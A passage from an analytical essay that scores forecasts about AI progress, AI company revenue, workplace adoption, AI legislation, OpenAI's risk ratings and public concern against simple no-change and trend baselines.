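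The 2022 results were worse. Alexander counted nine milestones that came earlier than forecast and none that came later, but none could have come later by early 2023, because the earliest median date in the survey was 2024. Two other findings are stronger evidence that the forecasts were poor. AI had already reached three of the milestones before the survey, including poker at the level of a World Series champion, which it achieved in 2019 and respondents expected in 2027. ChatGPT then reached five more within about three months, when respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. Researchers also predicted the order poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected AI to do tasks and how soon it did them.

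All these verdicts depend on someone deciding when a feat happened, which Alexander calls "hard and subjective". He had three judges, but two milestones still appear as achieved in his grading of the 2016 survey and as not achieved in his grading of the 2022 survey. These are transcribing speech in varied accents and turning a video into a 3D model of the scene. If AI had not achieved them, the number of feats that came sooner than the 2016 forecasts drops from six to four, and the results lean towards researchers having been too optimistic rather than "just right". Some milestones are also loosely worded, so reasonable people can disagree about whether a song is "indistinguishable" from one by Taylor Swift, or whether a program has really explained its choice of moves in a game.

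The later surveys have more milestones and more respondents, but most of the dates they forecast have not arrived. Respondents to a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do several tasks by 2028, including building a website that processes payments and fine-tuning a language model (training it further for a particular use). They expected AI to prove publishable theorems about 17 years after that. They were right to expect rapid progress in programming, but they did not expect research mathematics to follow so closely.

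Experts can also miss a threshold that AI has just crossed, or is about to cross, because nobody has run the test. In a study published in 2025, the institute behind ForecastBench asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters when an AI system would match a team of leading virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected this after 2030. When researchers made the comparison, they found that o3, released in April 2025, had already done it.

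## Revenue, adoption and economic effects

An AI system may be able to do a task long before anyone pays for it, and people may pay for it without producing more or employing fewer workers. Forecasters greatly underestimated company revenue and somewhat underestimated the use of AI at work. They were right about jobs and economic growth, but mostly because they expected little to change.

### How each quantity is measured

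Questions about AI companies are usually about annualised revenue, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Companies calculate it differently. Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (2026). OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of usage, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

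When a company is growing fast, its annualised revenue is higher than the yearly rate implied by its accounts. Anthropic's accounts show revenue of $17 billion for July to September 2026, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. Its annualised revenue was about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later. OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is $40 billion at a yearly rate, compared with annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the time.

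The two companies also treat sales through partners differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. News outlets reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that this figure used Anthropic's method, to help investors compare the companies, and that OpenAI's method gave $50 billion. The $20 billion difference is as large as OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, so a question about future revenue has to specify the accounting method.

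Revenue figures arrive quickly, though often through leaks. Data on use at work take longer because they come from surveys. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) describes a national US survey that has run quarterly since August 2024, which gave forecasters only about six readings by the end of 2025. Governments publish employment figures monthly and output figures quarterly, then revise them. Even the final figures don't show how much of a change was due to AI.

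### The AI Digest revenue question

Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the latest value. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, so the forecast was too low by almost half. It was still much closer than a forecast of no change, with a relative absolute error of 0.56.

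Epoch AI later pointed out that the starting value used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI's revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's was $0.9 billion, for a total of $6.4 billion before adding xAI. The table measures several forecasts against that corrected starting value.

| Forecast | Amount | Relative absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Survey median | $16.0 billion | 0.60 |
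| Threefold growth from the stated $4.7 billion | $14.1 billion | 0.68 |
| Threefold growth from the corrected $6.4 billion | $19.2 billion | 0.47 |
| The median's implied growth, from the corrected start | $21.8 billion | 0.36 |

The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from the up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion, so stale data account for about $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion miss, or 40% (nearly half on a logarithmic scale). The rest came from underestimating growth, which was actually 4.8-fold.

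This calculation assumes that respondents multiplied the figure they were shown, and many did, as Epoch AI found that they often extended growth of two to three times a year. A respondent who knew that the $4.7 billion dated from August could have allowed for 16 months of growth instead of 12, and tripling every year would then have given $20.3 billion. Few respondents seem to have misread the question, since only two of the 33 who explained their forecasts were clearly predicting total revenue for the year instead of annualised revenue.

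Most of the trend baseline's error came from Anthropic, the smaller company. OpenAI's revenue grew about 3.6-fold in 2025, to $20 billion, while Anthropic's grew tenfold, to $9 billion. Tripling each company's starting revenue underestimates OpenAI's by $3.5 billion and Anthropic's by $6.3 billion. A comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* describes tenfold yearly growth as Anthropic's usual trend. Extending that trend for Anthropic and tripling only OpenAI's revenue would have given a combined forecast of $25.5 billion, with a relative absolute error of 0.20. When two companies grow at different constant rates, their combined revenue grows faster over time because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total.

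Forecasters who could update their estimates did better. At one point before the question closed, 13 people on Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) had a combined estimate of $29.9 billion. But the question stayed open until the last day of 2025, and by then companies and newspapers had published most of the answer.

### Forecasts for 2026

Revenue kept growing faster than most forecasters expected. The latest figures, $81 billion for Anthropic at the end of October 2026 and $50 billion for OpenAI at the end of November, add up to about $131 billion. Counting OpenAI's partner sales by Anthropic's method would raise the total to about $150 billion.

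| Forecast | Date | Amount | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 | $90 billion | $131 billion |
| Straight-line trends, for OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 | $160 billion | $131 billion |
| Todd, for frontier companies | End of 2026 | $225 billion | $131 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic alone |
| AI 2027, for the leading company | September 2026 | $38 billion | $71 billion |

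The superforecasters predicted $90 billion, which OpenAI and Anthropic would have reached by tripling their revenue during 2026. According to Todd, the two companies had already passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast looks too high. If Anthropic grew 14% in both November and December, as it did in October, and OpenAI's partner sales were counted in full, the two companies would end the year at about $175 billion. Todd reports that a result in this range would still fall within his interval.

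The AI 2027 scenario's revenue figures were close at first. It gave the leading company $18 billion at the end of 2025, when OpenAI had about $20 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic had nearly twice the scenario's figure for that month. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027*, which explains the scenario's later figures, projected that OpenAI would reach about $100 billion by mid-2027, with two-thirds of it coming from AI agents that do whole jobs or large parts of them. Agents did drive much of the growth, but Anthropic led it and reached most of the projected $100 billion eight months early.

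The scenario did worse on valuation. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* notes that leading companies in the story are worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after the scenario's publication, but OpenAI didn't reach that figure until October. That is about a third of the scenario's pace. The timing of a private company's valuation depends partly on when it chooses to sell shares, which makes such dates harder to forecast than revenue. The median expert on the LEAP panel was much more cautious, expecting top AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million in late 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030, less than 7% a year.

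### What trend lines and companies expected

Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to each company's revenue to estimate when Anthropic would overtake OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, which put the date in August 2026, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. By the end of July, Anthropic's revenue was $65 billion and OpenAI's was about $40 billion, so the forecast date was slightly late.

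Epoch AI had also found some evidence that Anthropic's growth slowed in July 2025 to sevenfold a year. A statistical comparison favoured a trend with this slowdown over steady tenfold growth by 7 to 1, and the slowdown moved the projected crossover to December 2026. Steady tenfold growth turned out to be the closer forecast. From $9 billion at the end of 2025, sevenfold yearly growth gives $46 billion by the end of October 2026 and tenfold growth gives $61 billion, but Anthropic reached $81 billion.

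*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* notes that extrapolating the revenue trends gives $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI by the end of 2026, but calls these figures hard to reconcile with common sense and rough calculations. The companies' own plans were lower. OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for revenue to grow 2.2 times in 2026, to about $44 billion, and Anthropic for 4 times or less, to at most about $36 billion. A company may budget for less revenue than it expects, because overestimating revenue does more harm than underestimating it.

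By autumn OpenAI had become too optimistic. In October 2026 it expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, as Dina reported in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (2026). Growing at a steady rate from $50 billion to $70 billion over three months would have put it at $62.6 billion after two. Instead, OpenAI ended November at about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its expectations, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. A forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right, and much more accurate than OpenAI's own, even though OpenAI had the best information.

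A short stall in revenue growth can also make longer forecasts too high. FutureSearch's median forecast for OpenAI's annualised revenue in late June 2027 was about $95 billion, assuming it would grow by 20% to 25% a quarter in the first half of that year. If OpenAI ends 2026 at $50 billion, its revenue would reach only $72 billion to $78 billion at those growth rates, at or below the bottom quarter of the forecast's range.

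### How long such growth can last

The two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Growth this fast can't continue for long, because revenue that tripled every year would match today's world economy in about six years. Every forecast that extends the trend in AI revenue must therefore fail eventually, but this calculation doesn't help a forecaster predict when.

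You and Bye distinguish growth from better models and growth from diffusion, the gradual spread of existing products to more customers. Diffusion slows as a product runs out of new customers. Better models can start another round by making AI useful for new kinds of work, so total revenue may follow a series of stacked S-curves. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after the launch of ChatGPT, then threefold in 2024. Coding agents may have started a similar burst at the end of 2025. If growth follows this pattern, forecasting revenue requires predicting when models will next become useful for a large new area of work, which is as hard as forecasting any other capability.

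Recent figures are consistent with either a slowdown or another burst of growth. Anthropic has warned investors that its growth will slow, perhaps sharply. Its 14% growth in October would amount to 4.8-fold growth over a year if sustained, which is about half the earlier rate but still faster than the growth of almost any other company its size.

OpenAI's projections for 2030 are harder to assess. The company expects revenue to rise from $13 billion in 2025 to $284 billion in 2030, which means multiplying by an average of 1.85 each year. It expects advertising revenue to grow from $2.4 billion in 2026 to $102 billion in 2030. The Information doubts that anyone can take such distant figures seriously, and the short record so far gives little reason to take them seriously.

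### Ed Zitron's predictions of decline

Some critics expected technology companies to shrink. The writer Ed Zitron argued in a November 2024 talk that Meta was "kind of a dying company" and that Google and Microsoft were turning to AI because they no longer knew how to grow. *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, by the programmer Dan Luu, compares these claims with the companies' accounts. The table uses Luu's figures and adds a trend baseline, which assumes each company repeats its 2024 growth rate.

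| Company | Revenue in 2024 | Growth in 2024 | Trend baseline for 2025 | Revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $165 billion | 22% | $201 billion | $201 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $350 billion | 14% | $399 billion | $403 billion |
| Microsoft | $262 billion | 15% | $301 billion | $305 billion |

The trend baseline was within about 1% for all three companies. Their growth then sped up in the first half of 2026, to 30% at Meta, 23% at Alphabet and 18% at Microsoft. Their operating profits rose too.

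Luu concedes that Meta could be dying but not yet dead. Zitron gave no date or probability, so his claim can't be given a Brier score. Luu's criticism of Zitron's reasoning is more useful. Zitron relied on an outside firm's estimates of Facebook usage, although Meta's own figures showed no sustained fall. He also blamed one executive for damaging Google's search engine without showing that this would hurt a company with several other large businesses. Luu also examines many more of Zitron's predictions, and *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* describes the result as one wrong prediction after another.

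Growing revenue doesn't refute every sceptical claim about AI companies. A forecast that OpenAI will run out of money could be right even if customers keep buying. Landymore reports that the company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter of 2026.

### The share of work that uses AI

The LEAP panel forecast what percentage of US work hours would involve help from generative AI. The median expert expected 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market version of the question. Todd puts the actual 2025 figure at 5.7%.

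Whether 4% was a good forecast depends on the starting value, which nobody knew precisely. The market page describes 18% as nine times the starting value, which implies 2%. Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the panel's results puts the value at about 4% in November 2024. An earlier paper by Bick and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-assisted time saved at work so far* (2025), gives only a range of 1% to 5%.

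| Starting value | Relative absolute error of the 4% forecast |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.36 |
| 2% | 0.46 |
| 4% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 2.43 |

If the share started at 2%, the experts foresaw more than half of the rise, but if it started at 4%, they forecast no change and missed the rise entirely. The 4% starting point seems more likely, because it comes from a specific month, while 2% is close to the middle of a wide range.

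The starting value matters even more for later years. Suppose the share rose to 5.7% in one year and continued along a logistic curve. Two years after that, it would reach 11% if it had started at 4%, close to Todd's forecast of 12% for 2027, but 35% if it had started at 2%.

### Curves from earlier technologies

About three in five American adults had used generative AI within three years of its release, more than a forecaster would have predicted from the adoption curve of the internet or the personal computer. Forecasters often estimate how fast a new product will spread by looking at older ones, but each general-purpose technology has spread faster than the one before, according to Wagener (2025) in *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy*, a report for a technology industry association.

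Forecasters who relied on the history of fast-growing companies would have been wrong about revenue too. You and Bye note that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. A forecaster who took doubling as the upper limit would have predicted at most $12.8 billion for the AI Digest question, with a relative absolute error of 0.73. The survey median and an extrapolation of threefold growth were both more accurate. FutureSearch avoided this mistake because it noticed that the record time for a company to reach $100 billion had been falling by about 40% per decade, and asked what it would take to break the record again.

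Another problem with borrowed curves is that "adoption" covers several quantities. A curve that predicts how many people will try a product is little help in predicting how much they will use it. In Wagener's survey, about 60% of adults had tried generative AI and 17% used it daily, up from 12% eight months earlier. It assisted only about 6% of work hours.

The ceiling is also unknown. If generative AI could eventually assist with all work, growth from 4% to 5.7% in a year implies 11% after two more years and 28% after five. With a ceiling of 20% of work hours, the same growth implies 10% and 16%. The ceiling barely affects the two-year forecast but affects the five-year forecast more than anything else in the calculation. The LEAP experts' 18% for 2030 is between the two five-year results, nearer the lower one.

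### Jobs and growth

Todd writes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or GDP by late 2026, and that none had appeared. Like the crowd's 1% forecast for a federal AI law, their prediction was correct but no better than assuming no change.

Forecasters had good reason to expect small effects. Bick and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that generative AI saved 1.4% of work hours. Even if workers had used all the time saved to produce more, total output would have risen by about 1%, spread over more than two years. Normal variation in economic growth could easily hide a change of that size. A forecaster who made this calculation would get the same score as one who just assumed no change, despite understanding more.

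Their forecasts of other quantities provide a partial test. Panels and superforecasters underestimated revenue and the use of AI at work, so anyone who expected small economic effects because businesses would be slow to buy AI was right about the effects, but partly for the wrong reason. Effects on the whole economy could stay small while revenue grew more than fourfold in a year because the revenue started from almost nothing. You and Bye put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at around a thousandth of the world economy.

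Company leaders have predicted much larger effects. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Nothing close to this had happened by late 2026, but the period he gave runs until 2030. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that ten-person companies worth $1 billion will appear "pretty soon". The LEAP panel considered a more demanding version, in which three companies with at most five employees are each worth $10 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032.

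Questions about parts of the labour market may reveal more skill than questions about the whole economy. The LEAP panel also forecast the share of new hires at 15 large technology companies who have at most a year of experience. That share fell from 15% in 2023 to about 7% when the panel answered in late 2025. The median expert expected it to stay near 7% through 2040, which would require a steep decline to stop. If the decline continued at the same rate, the share would be about 5% at the end of 2026 and just over 3% a year later.

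## Laws, company decisions and public opinion

Revenue depends on millions of customers, but a law can depend on one governor, and a company's safety rating can depend on a few of its managers. Decisions like these rarely have a series of past values to extend, so forecasters have to rely on the status quo, base rates and what they know about the people deciding.

People can react to a forecast in ways that change the outcome. If a prediction market indicates that a bill will probably pass, its opponents have a reason to lobby harder, which makes the bill less likely to pass. The textbook chapter *What Can Be Forecast?* lists this kind of feedback among the things that affect how predictable an event is.

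### Deadlines and the no-change baseline

Most questions about laws ask whether something will happen by a certain date. If an event is equally likely to happen in any month, the probability that it happens within T months is

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

where λ is the monthly rate. The probability falls as the deadline approaches, even if there is no news. In November 2025, Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* gave a 38% chance that Congress would override state AI laws by that date. (Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money.) With about 13.5 months left, that implies a monthly rate of 0.035. By March 2026, the same rate would have lowered the forecast to 29%. Manifold was then at 24%, so the calendar alone accounts for about nine of the 14 points it had lost. The formula is crude, because legislatures tend to act in bursts before a session ends.

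The no-change baseline gives every new law a probability of 0%. If a law's true probability is p, this baseline has an expected Brier score of p, while a forecaster who correctly states p has an expected score of p(1 − p). The forecaster's expected advantage is the difference, p², which is 0.25 for a law with a 50% chance but only 0.0004 for one with a 2% chance, so forecasters can hardly show skill on unlikely laws.

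### Which base rate applied to SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, according to the veto message quoted in thezvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it. If he did neither, it would become law. "No change" could therefore mean either that the law would stay as it was or that the governor would not act, which would change the law.

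The base rate was just as ambiguous. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* counted 694 AI bills in 45 states that year, of which 90, or 13%, had become law. But most bills fail before they reach a governor, and Newsom usually vetoes only about 15% of those that reach him. A forecaster could have started from 13% or from about 85%, depending on whether they considered all AI bills or only bills that had reached Newsom.

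People who followed the bill argued about whether either number was relevant. In *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, a commenter put the chance of a veto at 80%, because the bill was unusually controversial and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, had denounced it, which the commenter thought very rare for a state bill. Newsom also had little to gain by angering her and the large technology companies. But polls showed support for the bill, and he might not have wanted to look soft on those companies.

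In September, while the bill awaited the governor's decision, traders on Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave 77% to a veto, 17% to a signature and 6% to the bill becoming law without one. Newsom vetoed it. The market's implied 23% chance of a new law earned a Brier score of 0.05 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.72 for a forecast of 85% based on the governor's usual record. Considering this bill's politics therefore gave a better forecast than relying on that record, but assuming that the law would stay the same scored a perfect 0.

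### A small sample of resolved questions

Few resolved questions about AI law have a recorded probability from before the outcome was clear. Polymarket, where people bet real money, had a market on SB 1047 with 519 traders and $554,000 in volume, according to Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill*. One of the last trades was a purchase of 500 "No" shares at 99.9 cents each, for a profit of 50 cents, which only shows that traders already knew the result. Kalshi's *Will Trump take down or change Biden’s AI order* (2024) resolved yes, so anyone who assumed no change was wrong, but its record includes no price from before the event.

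Play-money markets and public forecasting sites left more useful records. In June 2025, before the legislature had voted on Senate Bill 53, Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* put the chance at 47%. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and the market resolved yes.

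New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025 but had not sent it to the governor by late November. Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) asked whether it would become law by 7 February 2026. Within days of the question opening, the crowd's forecast was 59%, up from 31% a day earlier. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December. The Brier score is 0.17 for the 59% forecast and 0.47 for the 31% forecast, so it depends heavily on which day is scored. Good Judgment Open later asked whether a court would block any part of the law.

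Congress was considering the opposite policy. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. On 1 July senators voted 99–1 to remove the ban (Tene, *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*). Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) shows a final forecast of 3% that the Senate would pass a budget bill with such a ban. That forecast had not changed for a month, so it probably dates from after the vote.

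A trader in the Manifold market *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* expected the provision to fail because of the Byrd rule, which limits what a budget bill may contain. The provision was still in the bill when senators voted it down, so the trader predicted the outcome correctly but not its cause.

Late forecasts look just as good in Europe. Schoenegger (2021) asked Metaculus forecasters, *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* Their last median forecast was 30 May 2024, nine days after the actual date, but only one formal vote remained when they made it. Beck, Aldred and Morrison (2023) asked, *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* These are the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and Metaculus forecasters ended at 99%. The table adds Metaculus' October 2025 forecast for a US federal law regulating AI, which appears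 in a list of related questions next to Schoenegger's.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Score of no-change baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | 23%, September 2024 | No | 0.05 | 0 |
| California passes an AI safety law in 2025 | 47%, June 2025 | Yes | 0.28 | 1 |
| RAISE Act becomes law by 7 February 2026 | 59%, about two months before the deadline | Yes | 0.17 | 1 |
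| Federal law regulating AI before 2026 | 2%, October 2025 | No | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Senate passes a ban on state AI regulation | 3%, probably after the vote | No | 0.0009 | 0 |
| EU AI Act covers foundation models | 99%, final forecast | Yes | 0.0001 | 1 |

On the first four questions, where the outcome was still open, the forecasts averaged 0.13 and the no-change baseline averaged 0.50. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. The crowds beat the baseline only because Newsom and Hochul signed their bills. If both had vetoed them, the same forecasts would have averaged 0.15 and the no-change baseline would have scored a perfect 0. Four questions, three of them about similar bills, are far too few to establish whether the crowds are skilful.

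The wording of a forecasting question can matter as much as the politics. In June 2025, Manifold gave Texas's House Bill 1709 a 3% chance of becoming law. Texas enacted an AI law with the same name that month, but under a different bill number. The 3% was a good forecast for House Bill 1709, but it would have misled someone who wanted to know whether Texas would regulate AI.

### The State of AI Report's record by category

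The State of AI Report has a longer record on policy. The table groups the report's 69 graded forecasts using the labels in its *AI predictions for 2027*. The last column counts a partial hit as half a hit.

| Category | Forecasts | Hits | Partial hits | Misses | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 18 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 64% |
| Industry | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 68% |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
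| Policy | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 64% |
| Geopolitics | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 43% |
| Media | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
| Biology | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Talent and tools | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| All | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 57% |

In policy and geopolitics, 5 of 14 forecasts were full hits (36%), compared with 17 of 29 in research and industry (59%). With so few forecasts, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Partial hits were more common in policy and geopolitics (5 of 14) than elsewhere (8 of 55), probably because many forecasts in those two areas required two things to happen.

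For example, the State of AI Report predicted in October 2025 that President Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. He signed an order in December, but as the State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* explains, it set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and did not ban them directly. The Supreme Court had not ruled by October 2026, so the report graded the forecast a partial hit.

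Traders had trouble with the same forecast. According to *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, a post on LessWrong, Manifold's price was 19% soon after the forecast came out. It later reached 82% on Manifold's *SOAI#10*, where a trader bought "Yes" shares after the signing because the report's authors seemed very likely to count the order as a success. The market's title mentioned an unconstitutional order but left out the Supreme Court. A more careful forecaster would have estimated the chance of an order separately from the chance that the court would strike it down. For example, if the first was 60% and the second was 5% within the year, the combined probability would be 3%.

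At least four of the 33 hits predicted that little would change. Among them were forecasts that rivals would fail to weaken Nvidia's market position and that international AI governance would not get far beyond voluntary commitments. These were reasonable forecasts, but the no-change baseline would have produced them too.

Many of the missed predictions were too early. In 2018, the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. The 2019 report graded this a miss, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. The 2024 report predicted that early implementation of the EU AI Act would be softer than expected, which was later graded a partial hit. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to delay the rules on high-risk systems, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. A one-year deadline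 marks down such forecasts, which is right for someone who needs to know about next year but too harsh for someone planning five years ahead.

The authors choose the questions and grade the forecasts themselves, and their grading is uneven. They counted a forecast of $100 million for "dedicated AI Alignment organisations" as correct because Anthropic, which mainly develops and sells AI models, raised up to $4 billion. But *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* called their grades for the 2024 forecasts harsh and relayed the view that they could have claimed seven successes out of ten instead of five.

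That post also contains the only outside estimate in the record of how difficult the forecasts were. It is an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro that about 3.1 of the ten forecasts for 2026 would come true. The authors later counted two hits and five partial hits, for a score of 2, or 4.5 with half credit for partial hits. The forecasts therefore did about as well as estimated, which gives no sign that the authors had special insight that year.

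### How OpenAI would rate its own models

The AI Digest survey asked whether, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models posed before any safeguards were applied. The company's framework rated four categories of danger as low, medium, high or critical.

| Category | Change in question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
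| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void |

On the three ratings that rose, the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, much better than the no-change baseline's 1.0 but slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. One company gave all three ratings, and the models were closely related, so the ratings amount to little more than one test.

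The forecast for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons worsened the score the most. A model would reach the high level if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it could give meaningfully better help to someone with only basic training. Epoch AI found that many respondents doubted that models could invent new threats, and they seem to have been right. But either condition was enough, and respondents underestimated how much models could help beginners. When a question can resolve yes in two ways, its probability must be at least as high as the probability of the likelier one.

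Some respondents also thought OpenAI would avoid reporting high ratings, but the company turned out to be fairly open about the direction of its models. After the survey closed, OpenAI warned in its report on the research tool Deep Research that models were close to helping beginners create known biological threats and would probably cross the high threshold soon. A company's statements can be better evidence than a trend line when the question is about its own decision.

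By the time OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, it had already raised its ratings for cybersecurity, with Deep Research, and autonomy, with o3-mini, so those two questions had resolved. The new framework dropped persuasion as a category, and OpenAI said it would deal with that risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2025) showed one group's February forecast of a high persuasion rating as 41%, while another page for the same question showed 15%. These forecasts can't be scored against each other because the question is void.

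The question was about a model's abilities, but resolving it also required OpenAI to keep measuring them in the same way. Counting a discontinued category as "no" would have produced an outcome, but one that gave little evidence about persuasion. Someone who saw a 75% chance that OpenAI would keep the category, and a 40% chance of a high rating if it did, would have had to multiply the two and answer 30%.

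The new framework also changed how OpenAI rated biological and chemical risks. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave that question unresolved too, but Epoch AI later recorded it as a yes, judging that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old standard. If the question had been left unresolved, the average Brier score would have been 0.14, based on the remaining two questions, instead of 0.26. The forecasters' apparent skill therefore depended on a judgement about how to translate one framework into another.

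### Why forecasters overestimated public concern

The same respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. In a poll of 1,000 people, that is the difference between 20 people naming technology and about six.

The median forecast of 2% was high for this poll. Gallup asks people to name the most important problem in their own words and counts more than one answer if they give several. In April 2025, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, crime, education and race relations each stood at 2%, while abortion, terrorism and taxes stood at 1%. The median forecaster was predicting that as many people would soon name technology as named crime. A list of the other answers would probably have led to better forecasts than the starting figure alone. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters chose a small round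 number such as 1% or 2%.

The few respondents who forecast more than 5% often expected job losses or fears about AI safety to alarm the public. Large job losses did not happen in 2025, so the result doesn't refute the idea that they would change public opinion. The result also shows how errors add up when a forecast depends on several steps. AI has to become more capable, employers have to replace workers with it, the public has to blame AI, and people have to consider it more important than prices, immigration or the government. If each step had a 50% chance, the chance of all four would be about 6%.

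The poll also measures priority rather than concern. Someone can be very worried about AI and still tell Gallup that the cost of living is the country's biggest problem. An economic crisis could lower the share of people who name technology even if worry about AI increased.

If opinion simply lagged behind capability, concern should rise a few years after each advance, regardless of other events. Scores and revenue rose quickly in 2025 while the Gallup share hardly moved, but this is only weak evidence against the idea because a single year can't rule out a longer lag. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* includes another question about public opinion, which will provide a second year to compare.

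Events in 2026 suggest that other causes matter more, at least for now. Opposition to data centres became a major campaign issue in the US, and critics of the projects won primaries. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* attributes the change to electricity bills, land use and local opposition. In October 2025 the State of AI Report had predicted that a backlash would sweep the country and sway some of the 2026 elections, and Manifold traders gave this a 41% chance. The report graded the prediction a partial hit in October 2026, before the elections. Benchmark scores alone gave little reason to expect a backlash over electricity bills, and voters angry about those bills may still name the cost of living rather than AI in Gallup's polls.

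## When judgement beats a trend line

Forecasters have beaten simple formulas on some AI questions and lost to them on others. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 put people and formulas in direct competition on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Individual participants failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

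### Two algorithms and 38 questions

The two algorithms, one predicting no change and the other a continued trend, did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or slow-moving quantities, whose trends continued.

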